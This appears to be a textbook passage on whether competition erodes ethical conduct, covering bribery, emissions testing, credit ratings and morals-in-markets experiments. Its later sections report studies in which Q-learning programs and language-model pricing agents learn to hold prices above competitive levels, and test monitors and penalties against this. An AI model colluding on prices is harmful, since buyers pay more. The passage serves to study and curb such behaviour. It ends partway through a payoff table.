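Sometimes a seller's misconduct benefits the buyer and harms someone else. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that in such cases competition spreads practices that people usually blame on greed. His examples were child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

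Suppose goods cost an importer 100 and carry a tariff of 20. An honest importer spends 120, while one who bribes a customs official 5 to overlook the tariff spends 105. Once competition pushes the price down to 110, the honest importer loses 10 on each unit and has to start bribing or close. Competition spreads bribes less easily when they are charged on top of the tariff, because they raise the importer's costs and give the importer a reason to complain.

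Shleifer assumes that business owners value ethical behaviour and will give up more profit for it when they are richer. Competitors who cut costs unethically lower the market price, which reduces an honest owner's income and therefore how much she is willing to give up. For the same reason, he expects protests to have more influence on Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, than on a subcontractor that barely breaks even. He doubts that consumers will solve the problem, since most want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them.

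Shleifer nevertheless thought that competition was likely to improve ethics in the long run. It makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on enforcing rules and can more easily bear the financial cost of acting on principle. He also thought people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer. But these gains depend on economic growth and may come too late for an honest importer who is losing money now. He also warned that practices people condemn aren't always harmful, since the alternative to child labour in a poor family may be hunger.

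Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, questioned whether stronger competition makes ethical conduct more costly for sellers. Competition makes customers quicker to leave an ethical seller, but it also reduces the profit lost with each one. Suppose a seller earns 4 per customer and would lose 5% of its customers by refusing to cut corners. Refusing would cost it an average of 0.20 per customer. If stronger competition reduces the margin to 1 and raises the loss to 20% of customers, the cost is still 0.20.

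Dewatripont and Tirole proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, these two effects cancel exactly, so the strength of competition doesn't affect ethical choices. The result requires that sellers care about harm in proportion to how much they sell and that prices are free to fall. If a regulator fixes the price so that the margin stays at 4, losing 20% of customers costs the seller 0.80 per customer, and competition erodes ethics. Competition also erodes ethics when an unusually scrupulous firm or a charity is already close to making a loss and cannot cut its price further.

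The result is about sellers with a conscience, whereas Klein and Leffler's sellers have none and are honest only while it is profitable. It also assumes that people's values are fixed, although laboratory researchers have tested whether competing changes them. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2023) similarly found that a market with many small firms doesn't necessarily encourage misconduct. Such a market isn't vulnerable to misconduct if, for example, firms respond to new rivals by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction.

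### Emissions tests

Vehicle emissions tests are close to the case where Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to do harm. A car's owner wants it to pass, and other people breathe the pollution if it passes when it shouldn't. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 American states that leave testing to many licensed private firms and 11 that run their own test centres. An inspector can retest a borderline car until it seems to pass, or secretly test a cleaner car in its place. In 2011, police arrested four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 false certificates for untested cars, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet (2011).

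In a 2013 study, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State. Sites with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Pricing restrictions made it harder for sites to compete by charging less. New sites seem to have used leniency to win their first customers.

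Garages choose where to open, so areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But customers left after failing a test, which is fairly direct evidence of the pressure on inspectors.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings for free, while the companies that issue the debt pay for them. The agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy to pass ratings on. Companies want high ratings because these let them borrow more cheaply.

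Moody's and Standard & Poor's used to dominate the credit rating business. Between 1997 and 2007, a smaller rival, Fitch, went from issuing under a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry to about a third. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies' ratings changed across industries from 1995 to 2006.

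When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings of firms were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to moving about one firm in five up a step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and accounted for its finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was less statistically certain.

Ratings also became less informative. Firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Bond prices also followed ratings less closely.

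Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, in line with Klein and Leffler's argument. Ratings are especially vulnerable to this because a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, so investors are slow to discover bad ratings. The result probably isn't due to companies choosing only the most flattering agency, since the two older agencies rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the company paid.

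However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for instance by predicting Fitch's growth from its share in 1995 alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

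Evidence on governments' credit ratings is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another rival, did. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that competition inflated ratings.

### Where competition improved quality

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2010 that competition made stock analysts' forecasts more accurate. Analysts tend to be too optimistic about companies' earnings, partly because their employers want business from those companies. Hong and Kacperczyk studied mergers between brokerage houses, after which the merged firm often laid off one of two analysts covering the same company. Forecasts for those companies then became more optimistic than forecasts for similar companies, especially when few analysts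 had covered the company before the merger.

The brokerage mergers are stronger evidence than a comparison of markets with many and few competitors, because most of them happened for reasons unrelated to any particular company. Becker and Milbourn point out that the investors who use analysts' work indirectly pay them, and that analysts' forecasts are short-term. Investors can therefore see fairly soon who was right.

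Hospitals in England provide another contrast with emissions tests. A reform in 2006 encouraged hospitals to compete for patients while the government set the price of treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that death rates then fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from, without higher costs. They relied partly on deaths from heart attacks as a proxy for a hospital's general quality, since heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. Prices could not fall here either, but the patients hospitals were trying to attract were the ones who would suffer from bad care.

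Whether competition rewards honesty seems to depend on who chooses the seller, who bears the harm, and how soon that person can see it:

| Market | Who chooses or pays | Who bears the harm | When the harm shows | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | People nearby | Rarely traced to a test | More lenient tests |
| Corporate credit ratings | Company that borrows | Investors | Often after years | Higher and less accurate ratings, though disputed |
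| Stock analysts | Investors, indirectly | Investors | Within months or a few years | Less biased forecasts |
| English hospitals | Patients and their doctors | Patients | Partly visible at the time | Fewer deaths |

Ratings of insurance companies don't fit this pattern well. Insurers choose and pay their rating agencies, yet Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency. Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards, and the insurers that sought its rating tended to be stronger than others with the same rating from A.M. Best. Sellers of good products, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example, may prefer a strict agency. An agency can then compete by being strict, as long as buyers know that it is.

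### How rules direct ambition

The economist William Baumol argued in 1990 that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people find it profitable to do. Suppose someone can earn 100 by building a business that creates 300 of value, or 120 by bringing lawsuits that take 120 from other firms and create nothing. She will choose the lawsuits. If a change in the law reduces her gain from suing to 80, she will build the business, although she is as ambitious as before.

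Baumol drew his evidence from history. In imperial China, ambitious people studied for the examinations that led to official posts, where they could grow rich through corruption. In medieval Europe, nobles often sought wealth through war. He chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they don't test it. Kevin Murphy, Shleifer and Robert Vishny found in 1991 that countries with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster and those with a larger share in law grew more slowly. But fast growth could also attract students to engineering.

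Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

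## Does competition make people behave worse?

Competition can make a market more dishonest without changing how anyone in it behaves. If importers who refuse to pay bribes go out of business, the remaining importers are more corrupt on average. Competition might also change people, so that someone who would otherwise have been honest starts to cheat. Data from real markets rarely separate these two effects. Experiments can test whether people change, because researchers can decide at random who competes. The groups are then alike on average at the start, and nobody drops out by going bankrupt.

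### The price of a mouse's life

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech concluded from an experiment that market interaction lowers people's moral standards. Their 787 participants in Bonn could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratories would normally have killed them, but the experimenters bought and looked after any mouse that a participant saved. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice dying in gas.

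In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. They bargained for ten rounds, one of which counted, and 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. In a third version, with several buyers and sellers, the price of a life fell much further. Ordinary consumer choices differed little between the settings, so the effect seemed specific to moral choices. Falk and Szech suggested that seeing others trade can make it feel permissible to do the same.

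Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment could just as well show the opposite. Most shoppers see a price and decide whether to pay it, without bargaining, as when they choose between fair-trade and ordinary chocolate. The people who decided alone were therefore in the more typical market situation, and they behaved better.

Breyer and Weimann also pointed out that about as many mice died in both settings, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech answered that a deal takes two willing people, so if bargaining hadn't changed anyone's standards, only about 21% of the mice should have died (0.459 × 0.459). But some pairs can agree even when one person wants more than €10, depending on their exact prices. Someone who insists on €15 can make a deal with someone who would accept €4, but not with someone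 who wants €9, because those two would need €24 and have only €20 to split. Only the pairs in which both people want more than €10, about 29% of them (0.541 × 0.541), can never agree. Unchanged standards are therefore compatible with any death rate from 21% to 71%, and the number of dead mice doesn't settle the argument for either side.

Their other objection was that several things differed between the settings, including how many people decided, how the price was set and how many rounds they played. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. Students in Zurich could either take money or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, pairs bargained over how to split 20 francs, and agreeing meant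 no donation. In the other version, one person decided which splits to accept and a passive partner received the rest. People in each version played either once or for ten rounds.

| Willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest answer | Ten rounds, by median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

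Falk and Szech compared people who made one decision alone with people who bargained ten times. The same comparison here gives 41.2% and 74.5% respectively, close to their figures. But when the number of rounds is the same, bargaining makes no clear difference.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the researchers measured it. Falk and Szech classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, and the lowest of ten answers from someone who wavers will usually be lower than a single answer. Among the people who decided alone for ten rounds, 57 of 98 changed their answer at least once. Of these 57, 89.5% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less if judged by their lowest answers, compared with 42.1% if judged by their highest. The median answers were also lower than those of people who decided once, so measurement can't explain the whole effect. Bartling and colleagues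 suggest that people may feel a good choice in one round justifies a worse one in another.

This experiment weakens the case against markets, but it provides little evidence about competition, because when two people bargain over a fixed sum, neither can lose the deal to a rival. Falk and Szech's version with several buyers and sellers did involve rivals, but Bartling and colleagues didn't repeat it.

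### Paying to avoid harming others

Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao studied a market with rival sellers in 2015. Sellers could make a product cheaply and harm an outsider, or spend more to avoid the harm. The cheap version was extractive in the sense used here because the outsider lost more than the seller saved.

Many Swiss participants kept buying the harmless version at a higher price, and this mostly remained true when more sellers competed. Buyers in the market did show less concern for outsiders than people who made a comparable choice on their own. This experiment supports part of Falk and Szech's claim, but it doesn't suggest that adding competitors removes people's scruples.

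The harmful product was more common when the researchers ran the market in China, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. People may therefore follow different norms about what is acceptable when buying and selling. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on whether discussion could change such norms. Having traders take part in a public discussion generally made the market more responsible, apparently because it strengthened their belief that others supported responsible trade. The effect was much weaker when taking part was optional. Fairly traded products had about the same market share in China as in Switzerland in these experiments, according to the University of Zurich's *Socially Responsible Behavior*.

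### Forty-five tests of the same question

Experiments on morals in markets have used a mouse's life, a leprosy operation and a harmful product. All three are reasonable choices, but they led to different conclusions. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much the choice of experiment matters. They invited research teams to design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, comparing a group that competed with one that didn't. Of the 95 teams that submitted a design, they drew 50 at random, and 45 of these ended up in the study. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each. Every team had registered its plan beforehand and all the results went into the average, so nobody could leave out a disappointing result.

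The teams tested this question in very different ways. One had people solve puzzles and report their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. Those who competed also got 70 pence if they reported more than a rival, which let the team see whether competition led to more false claims. Another team offered £10 to whoever did best in a group of 25 at a dull computer task, then asked everyone how much of 50 pence they would give to charity. A third awarded worthless medals for rank and let people pay a small amount to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

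On average, people behaved slightly worse when they competed. Using each team's own method of analysis, the pooled effect was −0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.022. A uniform analysis of all the designs gave −0.086, with an interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. In a random pair of one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

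The results also varied across designs. In the uniform analysis, seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two gave at least suggestive evidence that it made people behave better, and 36 showed no clear effect.

Some disagreement would be expected by chance, because even if every design measured the same effect, samples of 400 people would give somewhat different results. The average standard error from this was 0.108. But the results varied by more than that. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect itself differs from one design to another, with a standard deviation of 0.169, or about 1.6 times the average standard error. For a single experiment, the two sources of uncertainty combine to

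$$\sqrt{0.108^2 + 0.169^2} \approx 0.20.$$

A design picked at random could therefore easily give a result anywhere from −0.48, a substantial decline in moral behaviour, to +0.31, a substantial improvement. If all 18,123 participants had taken part in one design, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.016, but the standard deviation of 0.169 between designs would have remained. Spreading them across 45 designs reduces the total uncertainty about the average effect to about 0.03 (0.20/√45). If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten designs would show competition improving behaviour even with unlimited participants.

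It isn't clear why results differed between designs. Huber and colleagues classified the designs by the kind of moral behaviour they measured, whether money depended on winning, and whether that behaviour affected the chance of winning. Together these features explained only about 6% of the variation in the uniform analysis. The 26 designs in which moral behaviour affected the chance of winning didn't give clearly different results from the other 19. Competition might still do more harm when cheating helps people win, since a real difference could have gone unnoticed with so few designs.

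More cheating in a competition doesn't prove that people's values have changed. In the puzzle experiment, a false claim earned 10 pence without a rival and could earn 80 pence with one. Someone with the same scruples might lie for 80 pence but not for 10. The charity experiment is a better test of whether competing changes people, because giving less to charity couldn't help anyone win the earlier contest.

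The average effect may also be a little smaller than the headline figure. Dropout rates in four designs seemed to differ between people who competed and people who didn't, and the uniform estimate shrinks to −0.066 without these designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated most informative didn't show a clear effect on their own, although ratings didn't reliably predict a design's result.

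### Losing, and being chosen

One of the 45 teams wrote in The Conversation that losing, rather than competing, may make people less honest. Its participants played a number-guessing game against another person and then an individual game that measured honesty. Competition had an overall effect of −0.1, which was not statistically significant. Winners were as honest as people who hadn't competed, but losers were less honest (d = −0.34).

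The team called this result exploratory and knew of no replication when it wrote the article. The subgroup was also small. If half of about 200 competitors lost, the comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.24. Because designs differ so much, the result might not hold in a different game even if it is correct for this one.

Winning and losing also seem to affect children differently. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a systematic review, reports that after one-on-one competition, children increasingly favoured merit-based rewards if they had won and equal shares if they had lost. The review found no consistent effect of competition on generosity. Some studies found that children shared less after competing, but another found no difference, and competition between groups led to more equal sharing.

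Competition can also raise cooperation. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes an earlier experiment with online trading in which competition made people more trusting and more trustworthy, especially when feedback helped buyers tell sellers apart. In another experiment, people competed to be trusted with someone else's money, and this nearly eliminated broken trust as long as others knew even a little about the competitors' past behaviour. In both experiments, people competed to be chosen, so a reputation for honesty could help them win, which it could not do in the puzzle contest or the competition for the £10 prize.

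### From fifteen minutes to twenty years

Participants in the 45 designs competed online with strangers for no more than about fifteen minutes and could expect to earn about £3. People might behave differently if they knew their rivals or had a career at stake. Small effects could also build up over time if each lapse made the next one easier. The leprosy experiment showed no sign of this, as the share of people willing to give up the donation stayed roughly level over the ten rounds. But ten rounds in a laboratory can't rule out a build-up over years in a job.

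Outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to compete, so if kind people avoided competition, competitive professions would attract selfish people even without changing anyone. *Competitiveness and Social Preferences* (Demiral, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of this. Its 398 participants first played three games that measured how they treated others. At least five days later, they divided their potential earnings from an arithmetic task between a fixed rate and competitive schemes, including some in which they competed only against their own earlier score. The most prosocial participants put 65% into competitive schemes, compared with 58% for everyone else. The overall relationship between prosociality and choosing competition was weak, and it was not significant for competition against other people alone.

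None of these experiments includes selection, which can have a large effect over the years even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose dishonest sellers do 10% of a market's business. If competition made every seller less honest by the pooled estimate of 0.085 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 11.6%, assuming that honesty follows a bell curve and sellers below some level cheat. If competition instead changed nobody's behaviour, but dishonest sellers grew 5% faster each year than honest ones, the dishonest share would reach 23% after twenty years. If customers caught them often enough that honest sellers grew 5% faster instead, the dishonest share would fall to 4% over the same period.

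## When is cooperation between competitors harmful to everyone else?

Two bakeries that lend each other an oven when one breaks down can both keep selling bread, which also benefits their customers. If the same bakeries agreed to double the price of bread, they would still be cooperating, because each would help the other by giving up customers it could win by charging less. But the extra money they made would come from their customers. Collusion is cooperation among sellers that keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement.

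When sellers collude, buyers usually lose more than the sellers gain. In the earlier example of two sellers who choose how much to produce, moving from the Nash equilibrium to the cartel output raises the sellers' total profit by 4 and costs buyers 14, so collusion there is extractive.

### What holds a cartel together

Suppose n sellers offer the same product and buyers all go to the cheapest. If everyone charges the monopoly price, the sellers share a profit of 100 per period and each earns 100/n. A seller who charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 100 once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, after which nobody earns anything. The threat is believable because no seller can gain by raising its price alone while the others sell at cost. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

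$$\frac{100/n}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

| Sellers | Profit each from colluding | Profit from undercutting once | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |

A cartel member deciding whether to undercut the others faces the same trade-off as a player against tit-for-tat. Having few sellers helps a cartel because each seller has a larger share of the profits to lose if the cartel collapses and fewer sales to take from the others.

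Quick retaliation helps too. If the other sellers need k periods to react, the seller who undercuts earns 100 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two sellers and a delay of ten periods, δ must be at least 0.93 instead of 0.5.

Sellers may also fail to notice a rival's price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for collusion between two sellers who detect a cut with probability ρ. For identical products, the condition is δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). If ρ is 1/4, δ must be at least 0.8, the same as for five sellers who always notice a cut. Public price lists can therefore help sellers collude as well as help buyers compare prices.

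Impatience alone rarely stops a cartel. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers who change prices once a year are patient enough to collude in groups of up to 21. If they change prices daily, the limit is over 7,000. Real cartels are rarely close to that size. Sellers also have to settle on a price and trust each other to keep to it, because competing is also an equilibrium. Talking is the easiest way to do this, but it creates the kind of agreement that competition law prohibits. Sellers who reach high prices without an agreement are much harder to prosecute.

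### Programs that learn to collude

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices without communicating and without any instruction to cooperate. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. For each combination of last period's prices, the table holds the long-run profit the program expects from each price it could charge now. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

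new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 6, the program earns 0.3, and its best estimate for the next period is 6.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.89), or about 6.03. The program often picks prices at random at first, but later it almost always picks the price with the highest estimate. Because the estimates depend on the rival's last price, the program can learn to respond to a price cut.

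In their pricing game, each unit costs 1 to make, and buyers see the two products as slightly different. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

where the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, called the competitive price below. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92, and each product would then earn about 50% more. Most of the later studies use the same market.

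The programs typically captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make. In the main version they captured 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few periods. As a result, undercutting was usually unprofitable.

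Some economists doubt that such results always reflect collusion. A Q-learning program updates its profit estimate only for the price it has just charged. If it tries a low price while its rival is also charging little, it earns little and may never try that price again, even if undercutting would later be profitable. Prices can then stay high because the programs stopped experimenting too soon, rather than because they fear punishment for undercutting. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin produced seemingly collusive prices in this way. Calvano and colleagues did observe punishment, which suggests that incomplete learning doesn't fully explain their results. Buyers pay the same either way, but a new rival could more easily undercut prices that aren't maintained by a threat of punishment.

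Other learning programs mostly end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard programs, none of them Q-learning, in a market where the cheaper of two identical products takes every sale. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had prices close to cost. Identical products create a stronger incentive to undercut than in Calvano and colleagues' market, which may explain part of the difference in results.

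German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. In a 2020 version of their study, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, with increases only at stations that had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that needed time to learn, but the researchers could not observe the software to check what it had learned.

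### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, which is impractical for most shops. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can set prices straight away. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent received its cost, the last 100 periods of market history, and notes it had written to itself. It could not see the demand formula or send messages to its rival.

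The researchers told all the agents to maximise long-run profit but tried two wordings. In one, they added that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They did 21 runs with each wording, each lasting 300 periods. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price.

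The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with worries about a price war. Prices were higher than in the original runs.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the pricing experiment with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Over seven runs with each wording, the average price was 1.73 with the first wording (17% above the competitive level) and 1.40 with the second (5% below it), although the wordings differed by only a few words.

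### Which differences break collusion

In most of these experiments, both sellers used the same program with the same goal and information. Keppo and colleagues varied each of these, using a version of the model DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs per condition:

| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
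| Both interested only in current profit | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model against a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| The same, with the Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

The ranking was similar with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but prices were much higher. Two patient copies charged 57% above the competitive level, which was also above the monopoly price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one copy was impatient, and 42% above it when one copy wasn't shown its rival's prices. These differences between the copies weakened collusion with both models, but they removed more than half of the price increase only with DeepSeek.

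Keppo and colleagues also tried three, four and five patient sellers, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. These percentages all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so solving the demand formula separately for each number gives larger increases:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Increase |
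|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, which for three is 2.00, a round number that agents might easily settle on. Four sellers colluded about as successfully as two. Five never settled on a common price, and the 1.51 is the lowest price any of them charged at the end. Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped buyers but did not restore competition.

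### Who leads and who profits

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which company's model ran each seller. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning before each answer. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

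| Four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that many buyers stopped buying. Those prices hurt buyers more than a successful cartel's would have.

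Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both models lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly held them steady, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. But when Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 and captured 59% of the extra profit, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and captured 87%. A law that held only the firm leading prices upwards responsible would miss the firm that gained most.

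After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. This differs from the quick punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its three rivals charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because few sellers tried undercutting.

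Lee gave every seller the same goal and information, varied only the model, and found no clear difference overall between mixed markets and markets with a single model. When Keppo and colleagues varied only the size of the model, prices hardly fell. Lee's result seems to conflict with the finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion, but both studies are compatible with the view that differences in goals and information disrupt collusion more reliably than differences between language models do.

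### The same model, collusive or competitive

Bichler and colleagues ran most of their sellers on a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found that its prices depended heavily on the information it received. In their market for identical products, each unit costs 0.10 and buyers will pay up to 0.36. When two agents received every past price and chose a new price each period, they kept prices so high that buyers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. Buyers got 95% when the agents received only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods.

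In Calvano and colleagues' market, the first kind of agent charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the markup over the competitive price. The full set of changes lowered the price to about 1.53, or 4% above the competitive level. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely in some.

Hiding a rival's prices from one seller doesn't always keep prices low, though. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It raised its price as its rival did, and the market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. The corresponding agent in Keppo and colleagues' experiment settled on a price early and ignored its rival's attempts to raise the market price. One possible reason is that Bichler and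 colleagues' agent received a summary of how well each price had done, which made a profitable higher price easier to spot.

Sellers can have good reason to adopt these agents even when prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods, the agent that saw only summaries earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Agents that keep prices high can also be exploited. Bichler and colleagues matched one against a fast-learning program that used its rival's prices, and the program earned 71% of the profit by charging slightly less. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

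### Remedies

Garra tested three remedies on the wording that had led to high prices, with seven runs of each:

| Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Damages deducted from profits for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| A third seller charging random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

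The agents did not know the formula for the damages and saw only that high prices earned less. Their notes showed no clear sign that they had recognised a penalty.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude helps. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But in *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written ban produced no reliable improvement across 90 runs. Their two sellers chose quantities of several products and could collude by dividing the products between them. Agents may recognise dropping a product as collusion less readily than matching a high price. The choice of model is less likely to explain the whole difference, because the second study also used GPT-5-mini, as one of its three models.

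Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had more success with a separate program that looked for signs of collusion in the market results and imposed published penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. This kind of enforcement is easier in a simulation, where the researchers know the demand formula. For example, Garra's damages depend on the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

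## Why do rivals race when each would prefer that all slowed down?

Sellers who jointly hold back usually gain at their customers' expense. When rivals are developing something dangerous, holding back can protect everyone, including the rivals, yet they may still fail to do so. A race is a contest that rewards finishing first and in which competitors give up safety or quality to go faster.

### Two developers and one prize

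Suppose two developers are competing for a prize of 100, and each can work either safely or fast. They share the prize equally if they choose the same speed, but a fast developer beats a safe one and takes all of it. If at least one of them is fast, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. One developer's average payoffs are:

| | p = 0.2, rival safe | p = 0.2, rival fast | p = 0.6, rival safe | p = 0.6, rival fast |
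|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
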